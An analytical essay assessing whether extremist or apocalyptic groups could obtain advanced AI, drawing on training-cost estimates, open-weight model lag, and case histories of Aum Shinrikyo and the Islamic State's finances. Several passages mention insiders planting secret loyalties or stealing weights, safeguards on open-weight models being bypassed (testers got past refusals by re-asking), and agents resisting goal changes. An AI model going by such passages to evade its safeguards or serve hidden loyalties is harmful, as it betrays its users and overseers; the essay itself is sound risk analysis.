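# Could ideological, extremist or apocalyptic groups fund advanced AI that serves their aims?

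## The question, and what it takes to obtain advanced AI

Companies and governments build almost all advanced artificial intelligence, and they want it to be useful and to stay more or less within the law. Some organisations with money want something else from technology. Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese religious movement, ran its own weapons programmes in the 1990s and released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Its members believed the present world was about to end, and some of them were willing to hasten that end. Jihadist armies, far-right publishers and a few lone misanthropes have since taken an interest in AI.

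The question is whether an ideological, extremist or apocalyptic group could pay for, steal or otherwise obtain a capable AI system that serves its aims. The most extreme of these aims is omnicide, the killing of all or nearly all human beings. Part of the question is philosophical, because some people doubt that a very intelligent system could hold such an aim. The rest concerns money, skill and secrecy, where most of the uncertainty lies.

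### Whether such a system could exist

The philosophical part is called the orthogonality thesis, a name that comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The thesis is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and this skill does not determine which ends an agent pursues.

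Bostrom argues that a system could be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths, and that it would be no less dangerous. This answers the natural objection that a sufficiently clever mind would come to see moral truths and act on them. His reply holds even if moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasps them is motivated by them.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent whose goal is to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal so complicated that the agent needs twenty years to check it would cripple any mind. Apart from such cases, he thinks the thesis is very hard to deny. Whoever denies it for some goal must hold that no efficient algorithm with that goal could exist, that no training could produce one, and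 that a whole human society, strongly motivated and with a million years and huge resources, would fail to design one. Armstrong also argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can probably build it with any goal that some human has actually had, however pathological, which would include some people's wish for everyone to be dead.

That seems enough, or nearly enough, to show that such a system is possible, although Armstrong does not count it as proof for the systems people could actually build. It shows very little about how likely one is, since even a sect with money would have far less time than a society with a million years. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for a designer who already knew how to build the intelligence. Armstrong expects real AI to come from particular teams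 whose methods will focus on "a narrow target in the space of goals". The teams with the money are aiming at helpful assistants. A sect that built its own system would share those teams' problem of getting the system to pursue the goals its makers intended.

Bostrom argues that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. Destruction alone might be such a goal, but apocalyptic believers often expect a remnant to be saved, or care a great deal about how the end comes and who brings it about. A goal with those conditions is about as intricate as ordinary morality.

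Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) wrote *Unethical Research*, which they believed was the first paper on how someone might create a malevolent AI on purpose. They list eleven kinds of possible maker, including armies, governments, criminals, psychopaths, unscrupulous safety researchers and doomsday cults. They describe the cults in a single line, as trying to bring about the end of the world "by any means", and give no example of such a cult or estimate of what one could afford. They deliberately leave out design details and concentrate on two conditions that would help a malicious builder, the absence of expert oversight and secrecy. The builder they describe spreads public doubt about the dangers of AI, or bribes a very small state to stay out of an international treaty, which would take a patient organisation with money for lobbying.

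A 2016 paper warned in passing that wide distribution of open-source AI code might let people without much technical skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one. The warning is more relevant now because open-source AI is worth converting, and little of it was in 2016.

### What a group might want

"AI that serves the group's aims" can mean different things, and the cost depends on which is meant. The most modest is a tool that follows instructions. A fighter who asks a commercial chatbot to translate a leaflet is using AI for his cause, though the model isn't designed to favor that cause and would translate other text just as well. Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has used commercial AI in this way.

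A group may instead want a model that answers questions about subjects such as history or scripture according to the group's doctrine. Gab, an American social network popular with the far right, has published chatbots along these lines. A more ambitious aim is an agent that pursues the group's goal by choosing its own steps and continuing without instructions. ChaosGPT, a program that an anonymous user set running in 2023 with the destruction of humanity among its goals, is a crude example.

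Goal-divergent AI is a system deliberately given aims that most people and mainstream developers would reject. The term covers the doctrinal model and the agent but not the tool, however vile its use. The tool can still do more damage than a chatbot that recites propaganda, so "goal-divergent" is not a measure of danger. The agent also poses a risk to its makers. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any final goal has reason to keep itself running and to prevent changes to that goal, so a sect that got the goal slightly wrong might be unable to correct it.

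### Four ways to obtain a system

A group can train its own AI system. It would have to pay for the training run, which is the large computation that produces a model from data, and for all the work that must be done beforehand.

A group can alter an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and change. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves and costs much less than the original training run.

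A group can gain control of an AI system that someone else has built. A rich sympathiser might buy the company, a thief might copy the model's weights, or an insider might build in a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

A group can instead open an account with a commercial service and use the model unmodified. It might add a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message.

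*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a range of access that runs from systems locked inside a company to weights anyone is free to copy. When people use a model through a commercial account, the developer hosts it and can watch how they use it, tighten the filters or close the account. Once the weights are public for anyone to download, the developer can do none of this, and it cannot take the weights back.

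Zhang also proposes judging hostile groups by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and how far ahead they can plan. The four ways of obtaining advanced AI require these to very different degrees. Using an account requires almost none of them, theft depends more on skill or a well-placed believer than on money, and training a model requires all six.

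### What a training run costs

People usually quote the cost of a single training run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date, using estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. As of July 2026, the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. These estimates cover only some models, and they include energy but only part of the price of the chips, in proportion to use. In 2024, Epoch AI found that costs calculated this way had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a trend that would take the largest runs past a billion dollars by 2027.

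A sect would more likely rent its chips than buy them. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that turns the size of a run into a rental bill:

cost = C ÷ (S × u × 3,600) × p

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, S is the top speed of one chip in operations per second, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and p is the price of one chip for one hour. For the H800, a common Nvidia chip, Denain and Wu put S at 9.89 × 10¹⁴. They put u between 0.15 and 0.35 for most training, and p between $1.50 and $3. The table uses 0.25 for u, $2 for p, and Epoch AI's figures for C. Its last column gives the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

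| Model | Operations | Chips for a 90-day run | Rental bill | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | about 3,000 | about $13 million | 148 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | about 34,000 | about $150 million | 150 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | about 260,000 | about $1.1 billion | 147 |

These numbers are rough. Epoch AI labels the operation counts for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative and has none for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5. Training by trial and reward also uses chips less efficiently than assumed in the table, so the actual costs could be much higher.

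Even so, Grok 4 took more than eighty times as much computation as Kimi K2.5, which came out half a year later, and the two score about the same. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some observers suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had made. If they are right, a group with a lot of money but mediocre engineers should expect a mediocre model.

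### Why the final run is only part of the bill

A company has already spent most of the research money by the time it starts the training run that produces a named model. It has tested ideas at small scale, generated artificial training data and trained models that it will never release. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told an interviewer that labs need these experiments before they commit to a long and costly run, because the run is worth the money only if the training recipe is right.

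Denain and Wu estimate how much of three companies' research computing went to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and under 10% of it went to those runs. Two much smaller Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their finances when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs made up about 23% of research computing at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, with wide margins of error on both.

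A newcomer doesn't have to repeat all of that exploration. It can read what the leaders publish and train on the output of their models. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. In theory, followers should therefore spend a larger share on the final training run. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

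For a fanatical group, I think those two Chinese firms are a better yardstick than OpenAI.

MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million, not counting salaries. With that, they built capable models that were some way behind frontier models, the most capable general models of the day. A very rich sect could conceivably afford this, and falling prices and the automation of AI research may lower the cost.

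Keeping up with the leading AI companies would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Accounts of Anthropic's longer-term plans differ, although both draw on the company's share-sale filing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a figure of up to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Either figure is far beyond the means of any extremist movement that does not control a large state.

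### Chips, power and people

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, as Epoch AI inferred from the company's disclosed power supply. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs some $38 billion to build and equip and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Nobody could hide a data centre that size, but an ordinary-looking start-up could plausibly ask to rent three thousand chips.

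Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, under rules that it has revised several times. Such restrictions can limit access to computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American site. But export rules sort buyers mainly by country, so they would hamper a militia in a sanctioned territory much more than a sect with a registered company in Tokyo or Texas. The sect would mostly face the same obstacles as other buyers, since advanced chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply.

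Staff costs are harder to estimate. A 2024 Epoch AI study attributed 29–49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 to research staff. That share may well be lower now because computing budgets have grown enormously, but Epoch AI relied on press reports for Anthropic's spending and could not separate staff from other costs. Recruiting from the leading companies would be difficult because they can pay a great deal to keep good engineers. In May 2026, annual revenue per employee was about $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. A fanatical group would have to outbid them, convert engineers to its cause, or hide the purpose of the work, which would get harder with each person it hired.

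### How far behind the free models are

All of this makes downloadable models more attractive. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, and the gap widens daily until somebody releases a better open model.

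Other measurements mostly give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the period from January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months. The longest recent estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which in April 2026 put one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap on skills useful for cyberattack than Epoch AI's general average. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and partly because they assess different models. Three to eight months is a fair summary, and the difference hardly matters to a group that could never have trained a model itself.

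The safeguards on these models, meaning the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm, are also fairly easy to get around. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) noted that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards however well it resists trick prompts. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks set by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the testers got past the refusals by simply asking again, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, against about $85 with the closed models they compared.

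The lag matters most for a group that wants an agent. On short hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind the closed models. On long simulated attacks, which require a model to plan and work by itself through dozens of steps, the gap was nearly seven months, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A group that deployed a downloaded model as an agent might therefore face defenders who have had better models for half a year or more.

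## Aum Shinrikyo's money, scientists and weapons

Nobody has documented an apocalyptic group training a large AI model. The nearest precedent is Aum Shinrikyo, which in the early 1990s had a fortune, about 300 people in its science department, and a leader who wanted to hasten the end of the world. It spent much of its money on weapons, most of which did not work.

The fullest account of those weapons is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), by a team led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig. It draws on interviews with, and letters from, former leaders, several of them on death row. A second edition, *オウム真理教* (2012), corrected some of the findings. The prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and the authorities allowed no recording. The head of the biological programme refused to take part, so the account of his work relies on his colleagues' memories.

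### From a yoga school to Armageddon

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who had paid a fine for breaking the law on medicines, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. The next year a magazine about the paranormal printed a photograph of him apparently floating in the lotus position, which brought him many new students. In 1987 he took the name Shoko Asahara and renamed his group Aum Shinrikyo, roughly "Aum Supreme Truth". It had 1,300 members then and about 4,000 by the end of 1989. By then 390 people had cut off their families, handed over their property and moved in as monks and nuns.

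Asahara's prophecy became darker as the group grew. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he first taught that he and his disciples could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only members would survive it, and finally that Aum should speed it up. He had said that averting it would take 30,000 monks and nuns, but Aum never recruited close to that many.

Aum began killing before it started its weapons programmes. In 1988 a follower drowned during religious training, and the leaders secretly burned the body because Aum was applying for legal recognition as a religion. A few months later they strangled the dead man's friend, who wanted to leave. Asahara then justified the killing with a doctrine that an enlightened person may kill someone burdened with bad karma for the victim's own good. In November 1989 members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer representing members' families,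 along with his wife and their one-year-old son.

Three months later Aum ran 25 candidates for parliament. The campaign cost about $7 million, and none of them won a seat. Asahara received 1,783 of roughly half a million votes. One senior member ran off with $1.5 million, and many monks who had left the compounds to campaign never went back.

Bleek treats this defeat as the trigger for the turn to mass violence. But according to Danzig and colleagues, Asahara had already resolved in 1989 to hasten Armageddon, and held off because the election offered another route to power. He reasoned that a loss would be a divine sign to go ahead. The election probably affected the timing of the violence more than the decision to pursue it. That spring he ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons.

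Asahara did not aim to kill everyone, so an AI that did so would not have suited him. He expected his followers to survive, and Danzig and colleagues think he meant the 1995 Tokyo attack partly to open the way for Aum to take over the state.

### What Aum owned and earned

Estimates of Aum Shinrikyo's membership vary widely. Bleek gives about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), by the staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that most officials and experts put the worldwide total between 40,000 and 60,000, with more followers in Russia than in Japan. Very few members knew about the weapons, and roughly a dozen from the inner circle carried out the attacks.

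The same Senate staff reported a Japanese government estimate that Aum's assets exceeded 100 billion yen, then about $1 billion. Officials had listed 16 properties in 11 prefectures, a large helicopter, boats, gold and cash, but the staff did not give a value for each item. One of Aum's leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion. Lower estimates of around $300 million also circulate. None of these figures is backed by accounts, and the true figure could be well outside this range.

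Aum's computer company paid $300 million to a single Taiwanese supplier over three years, according to police sources in the Japanese press. The company assembled and sold computers, so it presumably recovered most of that money. The payments are therefore a poor guide to Aum's wealth, though they do show that it ran a real business.

Much of Aum's fortune came from believers. Anyone seeking a higher state of consciousness had to hand over everything, from telephone cards worth a few dollars to houses in Tokyo worth millions. Followers paid $10,000 a month for headgear that supposedly matched their brain waves to Asahara's, and $20 for a small bottle of his bathwater. Aum also ran noodle restaurants, lunch-box shops, a fitness club, a telephone dating service, a babysitting firm and a tea plantation in Sri Lanka. One town apparently paid it $9.2 million to leave. The Japanese government concluded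 that Aum also made and sold illegal drugs.

Aum's largest documented weapons expense was Satyan 7, a factory it built near Mount Fuji to make the nerve agent sarin. The United Nations later put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million. That was perhaps 3% of the Japanese government's estimate of the group's wealth. Aum also bought a Soviet-made military helicopter, a sheep farm in Western Australia for about $400,000, and machine tools, which over a hundred members used to make parts for a planned thousand assault rifles.

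### The recruits

The Senate subcommittee's staff were struck by how many science graduates from leading universities had joined Aum. Hideo Murai, who ran Aum's science ministry, had studied physics at Osaka University and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry and reportedly joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university. Others had trained in medicine, biochemistry, architecture and genetic engineering.

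Fumihiro Joyu, Aum's spokesman, was the recruit most relevant to AI. The Senate staff, relying on a Japanese newspaper, reported that he had a master's degree in artificial intelligence from Waseda University and had worked as an engineer at Japan's space agency. Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed him, describe the degree as one in telecommunications and add that he left the space agency after a month. Both descriptions of the degree could be right, since a telecommunications student might well have worked on AI. Neither account mentions him doing any AI research for Aum, which had him work in Russia and appear on television.

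The month at the space agency is fairly typical of the experience Aum's scientists had. They had good degrees, but most were young and few had ever run anything large. They had spent much of their time since graduating on religious exercises.

Aum also looked for people in useful jobs. Former followers told the Senate staff that about a hundred serving or former members of Japan's armed forces had joined, though the military admitted to only twenty. Some of them helped break into a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries plant in search of documents on tanks and artillery. Aum members also burgled a laser laboratory owned by the electronics company NEC. Police investigating that burglary found internal floor plans of six major electronics firms and the names of dozens of Aum members who worked for electronics and chemical companies. Believers in such jobs could help a group steal an AI model.

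### The software firms

Aum's success with software came after the subway attack, when its leader was in jail. The government stopped recognizing Aum as a religion in October 1995, but an official panel decided in 1997 against outlawing the group, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so its members could go on running companies.

In early 2000 the Tokyo police discovered that some of those companies were writing software for outside customers. *From Sarin to Software* (Wehrfritz, 2000) describes five firms under the name M Group, which had won their first contracts in 1996. They employed about forty programmers, all Aum members, who worked for little or no pay, and this let the firms underbid competitors by up to a third. They mostly worked as subcontractors, several layers down, so the final customers did not know who was writing their programs.

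The police kept finding more customers. Kyodo news reports collected in *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies* (2000) by CESNUR, a research centre on new religions, put the number at over 90 organisations in late February and some 140 by 11 March. A later report collected by CESNUR gave 190 ministries and companies. Customers included the Defense Agency, the Tokyo police, the telephone company NTT, Honda and Sumitomo Bank. *Cult had access to police secrets*, in The Irish Times, reported that the police had paid two million yen for software meant for secret operations. They then had to purge the software and reportedly changed the number plates on their vehicles in case Aum was tracking them, according to a news story in the Cult Education Institute's *Japan Cult Used Software to Tap Police*.

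The army delayed a new communications system after learning that its firewall had a hole left over from development, according to The Japan Times' *Agencies examine software supplied by Aum-linked firms* (2000). The hole may have been sabotage, or programmers may have left it for convenience while they worked. Joyu denied that the work put anyone's computers at risk.

This was ordinary business software, far from AI research. But Aum's example weakens one obstacle described earlier, the cost of technical staff, because a movement that converts engineers doesn't have to match their market salaries. Aum's unpaid programmers were undercutting competitors five years after the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Forty people writing subcontracted code could not do the work of a frontier laboratory, though, and Aum had no evident way to convert the few hundred specialists who could staff one.

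### What the weapons programmes achieved

The table compares Aum's main attempts to obtain weapons of mass destruction. The casualty figures for the two large sarin attacks come from Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Other Violent Incidents*.

| Programme | What Aum did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Botulinum toxin, from 1990 | Made about 450 tonnes of culture and sprayed it at targets including parliament and two US naval bases | No known casualties |
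| Anthrax, 1993 | Made 10 to 20 tonnes of slurry, by Bleek's figure, and released it in Tokyo | No known human casualties |
| Nerve agents, 1993–95 | Made laboratory batches of sarin and VX; built a sarin factory that never produced any | Matsumoto, June 1994: 8 dead, about 140 injured. Tokyo, March 1995: 13 dead, over 5,800 injured. One man murdered with VX |
| Nuclear weapons, 1992–94 | Noted prices for a warhead in Russia; looked for uranium in Australia | No weapon and no known weapons material |

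The 450 tonnes is an estimate from the size and number of batches that members remembered, and nearly all of it was liquid for growing bacteria. The timeline in the second edition by Danzig and colleagues points to a higher anthrax total than Bleek's, with about 20 tonnes from a site in Tokyo and another 10 to 20 from sites near Mount Fuji. The Tokyo injury figure counts everyone who received compensation, but Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred people suffered severe physical harm. A fourteenth victim of the subway attack died in 2020, after 25 years of severe disability.

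The biological programme failed completely. One member fell into a tank of the supposed botulinum toxin, nearly drowned and showed no sign of illness. Several others accidentally breathed in the anthrax preparation with no ill effects. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had a dangerous strain of either organism. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* concludes that every reported biological effort either failed or never took place, and traces how false stories about them spread. Statements that the cult "had" anthrax in 1993 can therefore mislead.

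Aum's nuclear effort hardly got started. Police seized notebooks from Kiyohide Hayakawa, who handled the group's purchases abroad, in which he had written "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and listed several prices. The Senate subcommittee's staff could not tell whether he had talked to a seller, but they confirmed that one employee of the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, belonged to Aum. In Australia, the group bought a farm in an area with a known uranium deposit, took out eight mining leases and told a geologist that it wanted to ship the ore out in drums. It sold the farm about a year later.

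Only the chemical weapons killed people, and they fell far short of the plan. Murai had ordered the production of about 70 tonnes of sarin, and around a hundred members worked on the factory meant to make it, but the sarin used in every attack came from laboratories.

### Why so much of it failed

Danzig and colleagues put the most weight on tacit knowledge. Tsuchiya had a general training in chemistry and could work largely from published literature. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had the same access to books, but he had studied viruses and had little practice with bacteria. People learn to grow and preserve bacteria by doing it, as they learn a sport or a foreign language. At the launch of the study, Danzig said that a properly trained chemist can follow the recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism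 Threat*, 2011).

Slow feedback made the lack of skill worse. A chemist can find out within an hour or so what he has made, but biologists need much longer tests, and living material can change or die in storage. Endo could therefore blame the sprayers for each failure while others blamed the bacteria, and nobody in the group could tell who was right.

Secrecy kept Aum from seeking outside help, so when it needed a bacteriologist, it picked the least unsuitable person from among its trusted believers. It also preferred to build equipment it could have bought, partly to avoid leaving a trail and partly because its leaders believed they could make anything. Its homemade sprayers clogged, leaked and caught fire.

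Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and a participant in both programmes, told the interviewers that everything depended on Asahara's mood and followed no logic. Projects started and stopped as Asahara's enthusiasm moved from germs to gas to lasers and plasma guns, partly inspired by television cartoons. Rank in the group came from religious standing. Endo kept his programme going through years of failure because he stood high in the hierarchy and raised money, while the more capable Tsuchiya had to defer to senior people who knew less chemistry. Before one attack, an engineer warned Murai that the truck they had fitted out would catch fire. Murai overruled him and was in the truck when it caught fire.

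Rosenau (2001) suggests in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that cults may be the organisations least suited to making biological weapons, because a paranoid atmosphere full of fantasy is bad for scientific judgement. This is plausible, but Aum's chemists worked under the same leader, in the same atmosphere and with the same secrecy, and they made a weapon that killed people. Paranoia alone therefore can't explain why the biologists failed. The difference must lie in the people or the task, and probably in both, since Tsuchiya, the chemist, was better at his job than Endo, the biologist, was at his.

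Whims, haste and secrecy help explain why the chemists achieved so much less than Asahara wanted. Nakagawa thought the factory failed because Murai and his deputy didn't know how to manage such a large project and tried to reproduce a laboratory process at industrial scale. He also believed they could have got it working in a few more years. In March 1995 the leaders learned that a police raid was coming and had Tsuchiya's team make a fresh batch of sarin in two days. The sarin was weak, and a better-prepared attack could have killed far more people.

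Bleek attributes Aum's failure with biological weapons about equally to the group's often bungling approach and to the difficulty of making such weapons. He worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, so he is not a fully independent witness. He calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if the group had overcome one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it. A less inept group might overcome more of them, a worry that Danzig and colleagues share. They also stress Aum's persistence. The group kept returning to failed projects, often with a better design, and continued despite accidents that poisoned its own members.

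### Why the police waited

Japan had no law against making poison gas. Even with evidence that Aum was producing sarin, the police had to connect its members to a particular murder, assault or kidnapping before they could act. They also hesitated to investigate a religion. Aum had won legal recognition in 1989 by staging repeated protests against Tokyo officials and threatening to sue the governor, and it answered every enquiry with complaints of persecution.

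The police forces were also fragmented and paid little attention to terrorism. Relatives of the murdered lawyer found an Aum badge in his flat, but detectives did not call on the group until more than two weeks after the murders, when Asahara and several of the killers had already left for Germany. In 1993 neighbours in Tokyo complained of a stench from an Aum building, and officers took samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack. When sarin killed people in Matsumoto in 1994, near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a case against Aum, the local police suspected one of the victims because he kept weedkiller at home.

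In late 1994 investigators found chemical traces of sarin production in soil outside the factory. A newspaper reported the find on New Year's Day, and Aum spent the next two months destroying its stocks. A fingerprint then tied a member to a kidnapping, and the police planned a raid for 22 March 1995. According to the Senate staff, Aum followers in the armed forces warned the group about the raid. Aum attacked the subway on 20 March, choosing lines that ran past police headquarters.

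Yet even clumsy policing set back Aum's weapons work. When officers arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, Aum assumed that a raid would follow and dismantled its weapons plants. The complaints about the stench led Aum to move its anthrax work out of Tokyo, and it lost most of its good sarin in the scare of January 1995. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure can badly disrupt such a programme even when it deters no one.

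### How far the comparison with AI holds

Advanced AI did not exist in 1995, so Aum could not have bought it. A similar fortune would cover part of the cost today. US consumer prices have risen about 2.2-fold since then, so Aum's assets of $300 million to $1 billion would be roughly $660 million to $2.2 billion in today's money. The table compares both ends of that range with the costs given in the previous section. The first three rows cover only chip rental for a final training run.

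| Item | Cost | What $660 million buys | What $2.2 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the size of Kimi K2.5 | about $13 million | about 50 | about 170 |
| Run the size of GPT-5 | about $150 million | 4 | almost 15 |
| Run the size of Grok 4 | about $1.1 billion | part of one | 2 |
| MiniMax's research computing | $141 million a year | under 5 years | over 15 years |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, late 2026 | about $10 billion a quarter | 6 days | 20 days |

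On paper, a group with Aum's wealth could afford to do today what MiniMax did, but it could not come close to keeping pace with Anthropic. Even this overstates the group's means, because much of its wealth was in land and buildings, and because the yen has weakened since 1995 while Japanese prices have risen by less than a fifth. Adjusted for Japanese inflation and converted at 150 yen to the dollar, 100 billion yen in 1995 would be worth about $800 million today.

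The amount Aum was willing to spend on one project may be a better guide. Its gas factory cost $30 million, or about $66 million in today's money. That would rent the chips for five training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's, or cover nearly six months of MiniMax's research computing. Getting the hardware might have been the easy part, because Aum already imported about $100 million worth of computers and parts a year, so further orders would have looked like normal business.

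Having the hardware would not ensure that a group could use it well. A group that trained its own model would be in much the same position as the people who ran Satyan 7. It would have a few bright graduates, published methods and a process that works in the laboratory, but it would have to make that process work at a scale none of the graduates had handled. A sect whose leader demanded results by a prophesied date would be tempted to skip the small experiments that should come first, and its engineers might not dare to tell him that the training run was going badly.

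A group that downloads a model avoids nearly all of these difficulties, so its position differs from Aum's. Endo could not have passed on his skills easily even if he had acquired them, and switching from one organism to another meant starting almost from scratch. Model weights can be copied perfectly in an afternoon. They already reflect whatever Moonshot's engineers learned by practice about training Kimi, and the person who downloads them needs only the much smaller skill of running and altering the model. A capable model might also supply some of the practical advice that Endo lacked, although tacit knowledge is by definition hard to put into words.

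Testing is also far easier. The group can check within minutes whether its model now states the right doctrine. A failed round of fine-tuning doesn't poison anyone or produce a smell that neighbours could report, so the police would have had much less to notice. Part of Endo's difficulty would remain, because a model that expresses the group's beliefs in tests may not pursue its goal through weeks of independent work, and a secretive sect would again have no outsiders to check its judgment.

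Persistence would also matter more. Aum lost months of work, equipment and sometimes its members' health with each failure, and it still tried again. With a downloaded model, a failed attempt might take only a few days and some rented computing time, so a group as persistent as Aum could fail many more times before it got something to work.

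## What the Islamic State did with its income

The Islamic State, a jihadist organisation, governed its own territory, whereas Aum, though rich for a sect, operated inside a functioning state and had to hide its weapons work. The Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, in June 2014 and declared a caliphate the same month. In early 2016, after losing about a quarter of its land, it still ruled around eight million people, according to the Center for the Analysis of Terrorism's *ISIS Financing in 2015* (2016). By taxing them and selling their oil, it raised more money than almost any other extremist movement has had. It also took over their university.

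### Income and reserves

Nobody has audited the Islamic State's accounts, and estimates of its income differ by a factor of two or more. The Center for the Analysis of Terrorism, a French research group that used local sources and internal documents, estimated $2.9 billion for 2014 and $2.4 billion for 2015. *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), from ICSR, a London centre that studies radicalisation, gives up to $1.9 billion for 2014 and at most $870 million for 2016. For 2015, the US Treasury estimated roughly $1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Counterterrorism Issues* (2017), while *Islamic State Financial Assessment* (2018), from the Washington think tank FDD, gives $1 billion to $2 billion.

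The table breaks down the 2015 income. The American column combines figures from the Congressional Research Service with the Washington Institute's estimate for oil and gas.

| Source, 2015 | French estimate | American estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and extortion | about $800 million | about $360 million |
| Oil | $600 million | about $500 million, with gas |
| Natural gas | $350 million | counted with oil |
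| Phosphate, cement and crops | about $510 million | no figure |
| Ransoms | about $100 million | well under $45 million |
| Donations | about $50 million | a small share |
| Antiquities | about $30 million | not significant |

The lower figures seem more reliable. The French group puts oil production at about 40,000 barrels a day, so its estimate of $600 million in oil income implies an average price of $41 a barrel, near the top of its reported range of $15 to $45. At $30 a barrel, the total would be about $440 million. Part of the Islamic State's income also came as confiscated land and goods, which are hard to value and even harder to spend.

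Most of the Islamic State's reserves came from seizing banks, whose vaults it could rob only once. The U.S. Treasury thought the group probably gained access to at least $500 million this way in 2014. Adam Szubin, a senior Treasury official, later gave a range of $500 million to $1 billion, according to NDTV's *US Says ISIS Has Made $1.5 Billion From Bank Looting, Oil Sales* (2015).

### What the money went on

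Fighters' pay was the largest expense. It rose with the number of a man's dependants, and foreigners earned on average twice as much as local recruits. The Center for the Analysis of Terrorism estimates total military spending at several hundred million dollars a year, and a week of offensive operations used about $1 million of ammunition. The religious police, secret police and tax collectors cost tens of millions more. The group also released almost 15,000 pieces of propaganda in one year, including 800 videos.

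The Islamic State spent little on public services. Nine hospitals in the Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor shared $135,000 a month. Before the war, the Iraqi provinces that the group later held had operating budgets totalling $2.6 billion, more than any of these estimates of the group's 2015 income. By early 2016 the group had halved its fighters' pay.

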